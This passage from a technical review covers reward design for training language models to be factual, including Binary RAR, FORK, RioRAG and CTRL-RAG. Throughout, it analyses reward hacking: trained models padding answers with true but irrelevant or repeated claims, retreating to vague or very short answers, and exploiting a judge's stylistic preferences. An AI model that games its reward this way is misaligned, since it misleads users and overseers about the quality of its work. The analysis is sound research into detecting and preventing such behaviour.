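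The average F1 on seven question sets was 51.3 with the answer reward alone, 52.6 when search credit went to the whole response, and 54.3 when it went to the query. To test whether linking credit to the right query caused the gain, Huang and colleagues shuffled the credits among responses to the same question, and the score fell to 52.2. They repeated the test with a cruder signal, similar to Jin and colleagues' bonus, that checks only whether the retrieved text contains the reference answer. The score was then 53.5 when the credit went to the right query and 50.4 after shuffling, which is lower than with no search credit.

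The benefit did not come mainly from groups in which every answer had the same reward. When only those groups received search credit, the score was 52.1, compared with 54.0 when only the other groups did. This suggests that crediting searches does more than restore a missing training signal, though the comparison is inexact because either restriction also reduces the total amount of credit.

On 1,200 separate questions, the share of required evidence that the model found rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. But when the models trained with and without search credit found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally accurate. The training therefore seems to have improved the model's searching more than its use of what it found, although this is not a strict test because the groups compared contained different questions.

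## How is the model kept from saying too little or padding its answer?

Claim precision is the share of a response's claims that are right, so a response with one correct claim scores the same as a response with fifty claims that are all correct. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, points out that the single correct claim is much easier to produce. Suppose a model can answer a question with one claim that is 99% likely to be right, or with fifty that are each 80% likely to be right. The expected precision is 0.99 for the short answer and 0.80 for the long one, so training that rewards precision favours the short answer, which has almost no content.

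Precision can also reward long answers. Adding a claim raises expected precision whenever the new claim is more likely to be right than the response's average claim, and the claims most likely to be right are often irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and many correct claims, but it contained almost no information about Wildes.

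Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that padding can raise a factuality score. They fine-tuned one version of a Mistral model to write biographies full of obvious statements and another to repeat itself. FactScore, the share of statements that are true, was 54.0% for the original model, 83.0% for the obvious biographies and 78.0% for the repetitive ones. When they filtered out claims that follow from other claims and claims that would be true of almost anyone, the scores fell to 49.6%, 36.2% and 21.9%, respectively.

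### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering questions from memory. Their reward therefore measures factual correctness, not faithfulness to supplied documents. If F is the number of supported claims in a response and T the number of all its claims, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [better than the base model's answer]

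The bracket equals 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control the bonuses for detail and relevance. A response in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The claim counts come from VeriScore, which uses language models to extract the checkable claims from a response and compare each one with Google search results. The original program takes about two minutes per response, which is too slow for training. The researchers cut this to less than five seconds by running the extraction, searches and checks in parallel. Checking claims still occupied 32 graphics processors, compared with 40 for the rest of the training.

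The untrained Llama model judges relevance. It writes its own answer to the question and then decides whether that answer or the one being judged is better. It is instructed not to verify facts or let length influence its decision.

The 1 in the denominator of the first term prevents division by zero when a response contains no claims and also rewards detail. The four imaginary responses used earlier would score as follows.

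| Response | Right claims | Plain precision | F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| D | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Response D no longer ties with A and falls slightly below the group average of 0.54. This incentive weakens as answers get longer. A flawless response scores 0.83 with five claims, 0.96 with 25 and 0.98 with 50.

The logarithmic bonus keeps rising with the number of supported claims, but its effect depends heavily on λ. If 30 of a response's 40 claims are supported, the first term alone rewards adding another claim only when its chance of being supported is above 30/41, or 73%. This threshold falls to 72% with λ at 0.01 and 65% with λ at 0.1, so a larger bonus encourages the model to add less certain claims. When μ is 0.1, winning the comparison with the base model adds 0.1 to the reward, about as much as turning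 four of the ten unsupported claims into supported ones.

### What each part changed

The main evidence on the trade-off comes from an experiment in which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues switched parts of the reward on and off. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The original VeriScore counted the claims, using different models from those that checked claims in training. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer above the untrained model's.

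| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
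| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training for precision alone halved the number of unsupported claims, yet GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail bonus gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The researchers found that this model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Such statements raise both the number of correct claims and their share, which helps explain the rise in precision that the researchers call counterintuitive. The size of the effect is harder to explain, because at λ = 0.01 the increase from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. The paper gives one result per setting, so some of the difference between these two models may be due to chance.

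Adding the relevance comparison lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points, compared with rewarding precision alone. The numbers of supported and unsupported claims hardly changed. The two models therefore differed mainly in which claims they made, and a reward that only counts claims does not measure that difference.

When the reward included relevance, a small detail bonus added about four supported claims and lowered the win rate by 2.6 points, a drop that is within the range of chance for test sets of this size. The heavy bonus produced 88% more supported claims than the untrained model, but the win rate fell below 50% again. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose precision and relevance without the detail bonus for their main model. Its win rate was 65.2% on LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs, and 59.8% on biographies, but between 47.1% and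 52.8% on the other four sets. These results are stronger evidence that answers did not get worse overall than that they improved in general.

None of these rewards made answers less detailed than the untrained model's. One possible reason is the +1 in the denominator. Another is that the researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own most precise answers, which reduced the average number of supported claims to 17.5. Reinforcement learning could then add claims that the model could already make reliably. The experiment is therefore better evidence about padding than about answers that are too short. Short answers did appear when Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model with a binary reward and a KL penalty that was too weak.

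Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B using only the share of claims that VeriScore found to be supported as the reward, without a relevance term. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%. But on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of answers to general requests, the score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The model learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to replace informative details with statements too general to be wrong. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval score fell less, from 41.7 to 38.4.

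The relevance comparison reduces this incentive but does not remove it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much shorter rerun of the Meta training in which the full reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

### Rewarding coverage of key facts

When a model answers from memory, there is usually no complete list of the facts a good answer should contain. VeriScore estimates completeness by comparing the number of supported claims with the median number of claims in responses to the same question set, so an irrelevant supported claim counts as much as a relevant one. In RAG, the retrieved documents can supply a better list of the facts to include.

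Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use such a list in a method called RioRAG.

1. A language model extracts short key facts relevant to the question from each retrieved web page.
2. It merges them into a checklist and removes duplicates.
3. The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers.
4. If the answer exceeds a set length, a penalty reduces the reward more and more.

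According to the paper, the checklist includes checks across sources. The printed instructions have the model merge exact duplicates and report both views when pages conflict. They do not require a second source for a fact, so an error on a single page can enter the checklist and earn a reward.

Wang, Ren and colleagues trained with GRPO on 10,000 questions from ELI5, a public set of questions that need long explanations, without using its human-written answers. They compared RioRAG with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on previously collected pairs of better and worse responses. RAGChecker is a collection of questions from ten public datasets.

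| Measure | Untrained model with retrieval | DPO | RioRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: share of reference facts covered | 49.6 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| RAGChecker: share of reference facts covered | 38.3 | 61.2 | 66.3 |
| RAGChecker: hallucination | 37.0 | 27.8 | 20.9 |
| RAGChecker: faithfulness | 45.3 | 53.1 | 58.2 |

In this table, a hallucination is a wrong claim that no retrieved page supports, so a false claim copied from a page does not count. The improvement came even though the RioRAG reward has no term for unsupported claims. The model has to use the documents to cover the checklist, and the length penalty leaves less room for anything else.

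Removing the length penalty lowered coverage on LongFact from 72.8 to 56.2, even though longer answers have more room for facts. Answers grew during training while the reward hardly changed. The researchers call this reward hacking, but the nearly flat reward suggests that the model gained little from the extra length. Coverage fell more, to 37.0, when they built the checklist from whole web pages instead of facts extracted page by page. That was below the coverage of the untrained model with retrieval.

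Coverage can also give a short correct answer the same score as a mostly false one. Suppose the checklist has five facts, each correct claim in responses A to D covers a different fact, and all four responses are short enough to avoid the penalty. A scores 1, B scores 0.8, and C and D both score 0.2, although four of C's five claims are wrong and D makes no errors.

### How a model can exploit each guard

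The log bonus, the relevance comparison and coverage all guard against uninformative answers. Yin and colleagues use a fourth guard, a minimum claim count equal to the number of claims the untrained model made. The table shows how each guard, on its own, responds to three changes to response B, which has four right claims and one wrong one. It assumes that the untrained model also made five claims.

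| Guard | Delete the false claim | Add a true but irrelevant claim | Add an invented claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on claim count | Reward lost | No change | No change |
| Log bonus for supported claims | No change | Reward rises | No change |
| Relevance comparison | Probably little change | Reward may fall | Reward may rise |
| Coverage of key facts | No change | No change within the length limit | No change within the length limit |

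None of the four safeguards reliably penalises invented claims, so each needs a separate reward for precision or faithfulness. The model can also exploit each safeguard in a different way.

**Floor on claim count.** A model can reach a minimum number of claims by stating obvious facts or repeating itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is human. Yin and colleagues' template makes this harder by requiring a metric, a value and a date for each claim, but a model could still copy irrelevant figures from a financial table. The incentive to pad stops, though, once the response reaches the floor.

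The same tricks work on the log bonus, which keeps rising without limit. Even without the bonus, a trained model can still repeat itself. The Meta paper includes its trained model's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, which gives both the address and the founding year twice. VeriScore can credit such repeated claims.

Rewarding a response for being more relevant than the base model's answer has two limitations. First, a judge that does not check facts can prefer a more impressive answer that contains more errors. GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to those of its non-reasoning counterpart 68.0% of the time, although QwQ-32B's precision was lower (38.3% against 51.4%). When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on a judge's rating of overall quality, the share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. Second, the reward is yes-or-no,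 so once a response beats the base model's answer, making it more relevant does not increase the reward.

Rewarding a model for covering key facts can encourage padding, because the model can mention everything that might be on the checklist. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to maximise weighted coverage of machine-written lists of points for medical questions, without a length penalty. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. Average length rose from 2,432 to 9,195, apparently in characters, and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time. The damage was smaller on science questions, where the trained model's win rate was 38.6%.

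A stronger verifier does not stop the model from padding its answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained for coverage with a strong verifier gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The verifier applied the checklist correctly, but the checklist did not cover these faults well enough.

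### Combining coverage with precision

Ryu and colleagues also added two general requirements to the checklist, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, but the win rate was still only 4.3%. Giving more weight to items that forbid something raised it to only 8.5%.

Their own reward, called FORK, applies these requirements to each sentence. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. To judge necessity, a language model matches sentences to checklist items. Each item carries one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share equally, so repeating a point reduces the credit for each repetition. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the language model sets for the response. In its simplest form, the reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage:

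2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Responses A to D score 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.33 on the same five-item checklist, assuming that all the correct claims count as necessary. D now scores higher than C but still well below B, because it covers so little. Deleting B's false claim raises its score from 0.8 to 0.89.

The next table gives the results on the medical questions. Ryu and colleagues also tested a preference reward, in which a judge compares each response with the untrained model's answer. Unlike the judge in the Meta study, this one considers correctness as well as coverage and necessity.

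| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Preference over the untrained model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage and improved precision. The preference reward achieved a similar win rate with less coverage, which suggests that a comparison with the base model can prevent padding but gives a weaker incentive to include specific facts. Replacing the harmonic mean of precision and coverage with their ordinary average raised precision to 55.3% but lowered coverage to 26.2%, because high precision could make up for missing content.

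Ryu and colleagues introduced the credit system because language models are poor at judging necessity directly. When the training model decided whether each sentence was necessary, its judgements had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority view of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 when it judged factual correctness. The credit system did better in a test that removed sentences from responses, starting with those marked as unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences had been removed, whereas with direct judgements it declined gradually.

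The correctness check works without retrieved evidence, so using this reward for RAG would require replacing that check with a comparison against the documents. The checklist, like RioRAG's, could then not include an important fact that the search had missed.

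## Can an all-or-nothing reward work better than partial credit?

Every safeguard against short or padded answers gives the model something new to exploit. Chen, Asai and colleagues removed partial credit instead of adding another safeguard. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 only if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and a set of web pages. In their experiments, it reduced false statements more than a graded reward did, and it harmed the model's other abilities less. Yin and colleagues, however, had found that a graded reward worked better than a binary one.

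### How Binary RAR scores a response

The trained model answers from memory, and only the verifier has access to web pages. Chen and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and used GPT-4.1 to select the prompts whose stored responses contained checkable facts. They then used each stored response as a Google search query and saved up to ten pages, dropping any prompt that yielded fewer than three.

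During training, a program scores each new response as follows.

1. BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, selects eight passages from the saved pages. Each passage is up to 512 tokens long.
2. Qwen3-32B reads the prompt, the response and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
3. The response earns 1 if Qwen3-32B finds none and 0 if it finds any.

The verifier's instructions list wrong dates, numbers, names, causes and sequences of events as errors. Omissions do not count, and neither do details the passages never mention. Suppose a response adds that a politician studied law in Leeds, but the saved pages don't mention the politician's education. The response can still earn a reward of 1, whether or not the detail is true. In RAG, an unsupported detail is a hallucination, so Binary RAR would need a stricter rule for RAG.

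Saving pages in advance avoids a web search for every response, but the pages are suited to the claims in the stored response. A new response that makes different claims may pass because none of the pages covers them. Reading the whole response at once also saves computation. Training processed responses two to four times as fast as it did with VeriScore, which checks each claim separately.

One confirmed error is enough to decide an all-or-nothing score, so a checker could save still more work by starting with the weakest claim. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) trains a second model to pick out the most likely error in a response and verifies only that. This method outperformed exhaustive verification.

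Like the no-error reward discussed earlier, Binary RAR does not reward a fuller answer more than a short one. Only the KL penalty discourages the model from saying less.

### Results on two models

Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, once with Binary RAR and once with the graded VeriScore reward described earlier. Each cell below lists the Qwen3-8B result first, then the Qwen3-4B result.

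| Measure | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% / 66.2% | 40.6% / 46.9% | 37.5% / 37.7% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% / 68.7% | 42.3% / 62.2% | 27.6% / 41.9% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 / 41.7 | 42.2 / 38.4 | 53.9 / 43.0 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 / 58.7 | 59.6 / 57.5 | 62.2 / 58.2 |

For the larger model, Binary RAR's advantage on long answers is small and comes almost entirely from biographies. On the other test set, which asks about people, places and things of all kinds, the rates were 29.2% with Binary RAR and 29.5% with VeriScore. The VeriScore run was also half as long as the Binary RAR run. However, the test counts a claim as false unless retrieved text supports it, which is closer to VeriScore's rule than to Binary RAR's, so the choice of measure did not help Binary RAR.

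The two rewards differ most clearly on AlpacaEval, but the comparison is flawed. Chen and colleagues planned to stop a run when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark. The VeriScore model they report lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so it seems to come from after the point where the run should have stopped. An earlier checkpoint would probably have scored better on AlpacaEval but made more false claims.

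Biographies show most clearly what the larger model learned. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Wrong claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. (These counts imply error rates of 71% and 37%. The published rates are 76.2% and 45.8%, probably because they average the rates of individual biographies, which gives short ones as much weight as long ones.) Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, with almost no loss in score.

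With short questions, the model mostly learned to decline. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about entities of varying fame, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The published figures imply that the share of questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. The model had not lost the knowledge, because when the instructions required an answer to every question, its accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training.

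Other researchers have not found such a clear advantage. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with each of the two rewards and found little difference between the rewards' results. Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of any factuality method they reran.

### What the KL penalty preserves

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the result. They state that Binary RAR makes responses with errors less probable and preserves the distribution of error-free ones. This follows from a known property of the training objective, which Dymetman proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

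For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Define a new distribution p by

p(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the divergence between π and p gives

KL(π ‖ p) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p)

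The left side is the training objective. On the right, Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible policy is therefore p. For any two responses,

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If both responses earn the same reward, the last factor is 1, and training does not change their relative probabilities. A binary reward gives every error-free response the same value, 1, so the optimum keeps the untrained model's relative probabilities among them, and so its tendencies in style and content.

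However, exact claim precision has the same property, because it also gives every error-free response a reward of 1. Suppose the untrained model produces only the four imaginary responses, with the probabilities in the second column below. The other columns give the optimum at β = 0.001, the value used for Qwen3-8B, assuming that the verifier catches every false claim.

| Response | Untrained model | Binary RAR | Precision, complete pages | Precision, pages omit one of A's facts |
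|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 of 5 right) | 20% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| B (4 of 5 right) | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C (1 of 5 right) | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| D (1 of 1 right) | 10% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

Response B earns partial credit of 0.8 under precision, but scoring 0.2 below A multiplies its probability relative to A by e^(−200), which is practically zero. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer a binary reward to a graded one as long as the score is exact.

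At the optimum, the difference comes from flaws in the score. At β = 0.001, a spurious difference of 0.01 between the average rewards of two responses changes their relative probability by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. In the last column, the saved pages do not mention one of A's true claims, so VeriScore counts it as unsupported and A's score drops to 0.8. The optimum then consists entirely of D. Binary RAR would still give A full marks, since nothing contradicts the claim. Statements too general to be wrong are also easy to support, which may be why the VeriScore model drifted towards them.

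The extra 1 in the denominator of the Meta researchers' reward has a similar effect, because it gives longer flawless answers slightly higher scores. At the optimum, even a small difference in score outweighs almost any tendency of the untrained model, and here the difference favours long answers.

Binary RAR can also have this problem, because a verifier that wrongly rejects some correct claims fails long flawless responses more often than short ones. With the 1% error rate from the earlier example, flawless responses with 20 claims earn 0.13 less on average than those with five. That difference would overwhelm the untrained model's preferences just as thoroughly, but in favour of short answers. A verifier that reads the whole response at once may behave differently, but a longer response still gives it more chances to report a false contradiction.

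Training can preserve relative probabilities and still reduce detail. Even with a perfect verifier, D's share rises from 10% to 33% in the table, because most of the untrained model's five-claim responses contained errors. Long answers are more likely to contain an error, so removing flawed responses removes a larger share of the long ones. If a model gives five-claim and 20-claim answers equally often, and each claim has a 95% chance of being right, 68% of its error-free answers will have five claims.

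The optimum is also a poor description of the trained models. According to Dymetman, if a share *s* of the untrained model's responses earn a binary reward of 1, the share at the optimum is

s · exp(1/β) / (1 − s + s · exp(1/β))

With *s* at 5%, a β of about 0.19 would already raise the share to 90%. Chen and colleagues used a value almost 200 times smaller for Qwen3-8B, so at the optimum practically no response would contain an error that the verifier could detect. Yet 37.5% of the trained model's claims in long answers were false. The verifier must have missed some of these errors, but training probably also stopped far short of the optimum. The formula is also only approximate, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the balance between reward and penalty. The behavior that the reward encourages during training therefore matters at least as much as the optimum.

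### Is partial credit itself the problem?

VeriScore differs from Binary RAR in the number of values it can take, and also in that it scores claims separately and penalises unsupported ones. Chen and colleagues tested three other rewards that each share some features with Binary RAR.

| Reward | Possible values | Do unsupported claims lower it? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Many | Yes | Irrelevant or very general statements |
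| VeriScore, 1 above a threshold of 0.5 | Two | Yes | Sensitive to style, less useful answers |
| Share of claims not contradicted | Many | No | Correct but less relevant statements |
| Verifier's rating from 0 to 10 | Eleven | No | Imitates styles the verifier favours |
| Binary RAR | Two | No | General abilities mostly kept |

The thresholded reward has only two values but still led to worse answers on AlpacaEval, so making a reward binary is not enough to prevent this. It is not a strict all-or-nothing reward, though, because a response can pass with almost half of its claims unsupported. Accepting unsupported claims was not enough either, since rewarding the share of claims that were not contradicted also led to worse answers.

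The three versions based on VeriScore are vulnerable to padding, as described earlier, because extra safe statements can raise the score of a flawed response. Even with the threshold, a response with four supported claims out of ten fails, but passes if three safe ones are added. Under Binary RAR, adding a claim can never turn a failure into a pass, and it may introduce an error. This difference applies from the first update, when most long answers still contain mistakes. Scoring the share of correct claims has this disadvantage even with a perfect verifier, but a graded reward that counts errors would not.

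The comparison with the 0-to-10 rating comes closest to isolating the effect of grading, because both rewards use the same verifier and judge the whole response. For the rating, the verifier is told to score its confidence that the response contains no error, with 8 to 10 meaning very confident. Two flawless responses can therefore earn 8 and 10 for reasons unrelated to the facts, and the model learned to exploit this. A yes-or-no question removes most of these differences. The result supports a binary reward when finer differences in score are unreliable. Chen and colleagues present these comparisons as points on a scatter plot and report no repeat runs, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

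When the graded score is an exact measurement, replacing it with a binary reward can hurt performance. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned to draw a box around an object in a picture. The graded reward was the area shared by the drawn and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover. Two binary versions gave 1 if this ratio exceeded 0.5 or 0.75. All three models placed about 78% of boxes well enough to pass the 0.5 test, but the models trained on binary rewards did worse than the graded one on tests stricter than their own threshold. Sampling more attempts did not close the gap. The graded and binary rewards used different training algorithms, which may account for part of the gap. No verifier measures the truth of a biography as exactly as a program can measure the overlap of two boxes.

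### When the penalty is too weak

Binary RAR also failed in one of Chen and colleagues' tests. With β at 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which reduced errors but lowered its AlpacaEval score. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without such a collapse, and the main Qwen3-4B run used 0.003, so the test was probably on the smaller model. A setting that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another, and developers have to find a safe one for each model by trial.

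In the lay summary of the ICML paper, Chen and colleagues write that models cannot cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers, but their own test shows that models can if the penalty is weak.

The formula for the optimum does not predict this sensitivity. With a perfect verifier, errors would be virtually absent at either value of β, and the mix of error-free responses would be the same. A stronger penalty may slow the drift towards short answers, so that training ends before it has gone far. Alternatively, the verifier may accept short answers more often than flawless long ones. If the gap is 4 percentage points, it multiplies the odds of a short answer over a flawless long one at the optimum by e^40 at β = 0.001, but only by about e^13 at β = 0.003.

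Dymetman offers a third explanation, that the model may be unable to represent the optimum. A neural network cannot assign every possible set of probabilities to whole responses, and repeating a few safe responses may be much easier for it than keeping the full variety of error-free ones. When β is small, a slight gain in the pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety.

In a toy example of this, the responses are sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last digits match. The trained model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it cannot directly match the last digit to the first. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone, although the ideal optimum would give about half of the probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. Large language models are far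 more flexible than this toy model, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a proof. But like a repeated digit, a brief, noncommittal answer is an easy pattern to learn, and it passes for almost any prompt.

### Why Yin and colleagues found the opposite

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Yin and colleagues compared the faithfulness of the answers and the smoothness of the reward curve. On the nearest equivalent to faithfulness, false claims in long answers, Binary RAR beat VeriScore by only 3.1 points with Qwen3-8B. Its large advantage was on AlpacaEval, which tests general abilities. Yin and colleagues report no such test, so their graded reward could have damaged those abilities without affecting their results.

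The graded reward that Yin and colleagues designed is also harder to exploit than VeriScore. It counts errors rather than measuring the share of supported claims, so safe statements cannot offset a mistake, and its minimum claim count limits the reward for padding. Its four-part template should also leave less room for style to affect the score than checking open-ended claims against web pages does. VeriScore's failure is therefore weak evidence against this reward.

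The two studies also differ in whether the model sees the documents. A model that answers from memory, like Chen and colleagues', often does not know the right fact, so its best way to avoid an error is to leave the claim out, which an all-or-nothing reward encourages. Yin and colleagues' model reads the documents. If it gives the wrong date for an earnings figure, the documents usually contain the right one, and the model needs to learn to copy it correctly. A graded reward can reinforce a response that gets two more dates right than the others, even if one error remains, whereas an all-or-nothing reward treats them all as failures. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither group ran both rewards with and without documents in the model's input.

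The training set-ups also favoured different rewards. Chen and colleagues used 16 prompts and 128 responses per update, while Yin and colleagues appear to have used 16 responses. If half of all responses pass, the standard deviation of the average binary reward is 0.044 with 128 responses, compared with the 0.125 calculated earlier for 16, so a binary reward curve would look much smoother in the larger set-up. The theoretical case for a binary reward also depends on a penalty for moving away from the untrained model. The formula Yin and colleagues print has no such penalty, so that case does not apply to their comparison.

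An all-or-nothing reward can work when the model reads the documents. Wang and colleagues trained two models partly on questions about supplied texts of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens. The main reward was 1 only if the text supported every claim in the response, a stricter rule than Binary RAR's. They subtracted up to 0.2 for garbled or repetitive output and up to 0.2 for answers with little detail, and they used no KL penalty. In a separate comparison, a graded version of the claim reward did only marginally better than the binary one.

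The table gives FACTS Grounding results for the version of training that scored only the final answer. FACTS Grounding tests long answers based on supplied documents. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Model | Claims supported | Claims per response | Supported claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, untrained | 85.2% | 14.2 | 12.1 |
| MiMo-7B, trained | 95.4% | 6.2 | 5.9 |
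| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 83.6% | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 92.6% | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Both models became more faithful, but MiMo-7B lost about half of its supported claims and Qwen3-4B about 40%, despite the deduction for thin answers. With Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all of its correct claims in biographies. The missing KL penalty is a likely reason for the difference. The stricter rule may also have contributed, because it encourages the model to drop any true statement that the verifier might fail to find in a long text.

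## Can the model's own probabilities supply the reward?

Most of the rewards described so far need either a reference answer or a second model that checks the response. Another possible source of reward is the trained model's own probabilities. If an answer is based on a document, the model should give that answer a much lower probability when the document is removed. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Ant Group, turns this drop in probability into a reward.

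### How CTRL-RAG scores a response

After the model writes a response, the program adds up the natural logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens. The sum, called the log-likelihood, is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable response. The program calculates it first with all the documents in the prompt, then with each supporting document left out in turn. It keeps the lowest of the later values, which shows how much the most important document contributed.

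Write S for the log-likelihood with all the documents, S⁻ for the lowest value with one missing, and T for the number of tokens. The reward is then

E = S − S⁻

R = E / √T if E is above 1, otherwise 0

Suppose a response of 36 tokens has a log-likelihood of −12 with all the documents and −30 without the most important one. E is the difference, 18, and dividing it by the square root of 36 gives a reward of 3. The whole response is e^18, or about 66 million, times as probable with the document as without it. If the difference is spread evenly over the 36 tokens, each token is about 1.65 times as probable.

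This calculation needs no judge model, but it slows down training. With two supporting documents, the model has to process every response three times.

### What the threshold and the square root prevent

The threshold of 1 removes noise, since leaving out a document changes the probabilities slightly even when the response doesn't use it. When Tan and colleagues examined responses that scored below 1, over 95% contained no recognisable information from the supporting documents. Without a threshold, GRPO could magnify tiny differences among such responses into large advantages. Adding the threshold raised average accuracy on seven tests from 81.8% to 82.3%.

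Dividing by the square root of length reduces the incentive to write more. The table compares the 36-token response with one four times as long that gains as much per token from the document.

| E divided by | 36 tokens, E = 18 | 144 tokens, E = 72 | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 72 | Repetitive text up to the length limit |
| √T | 3 | 6 | Length rose, then levelled off |
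| T | 0.5 | 0.5 | Length stayed the same and learning was slow |

The square root is a compromise, because the longer response still gets twice the reward. Extra text raises the reward whenever its average gain per token is more than about half the response's average so far. Repetition should usually fall below this level, because once a response has stated a fact, the model can predict the same words from the earlier text, even without the document.

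Using the most important document instead of the average over all supporting documents made almost no difference, at 82.3% against 82.2%.

### Reliance on a document is not agreement with it

The reward measures how much a response depends on the documents, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. In the Moutai example, a model would be unlikely to produce the earnings figure of 70.86 yuan per share without the document. Removing the document would make the response far less probable, so the response would probably receive a high reward despite its wrong date. A fact the model learned well in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, stays probable without any document, so it receives almost no reward even if the documents support it.

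Tan and colleagues address a related problem, "faithfully wrong" answers, in which the model accurately repeats a document that is wrong. They rescale the rewards in each group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. They then multiply each rescaled reward by a correctness score, which is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If they added the two scores instead, a wrong answer could earn credit for relying on the documents.

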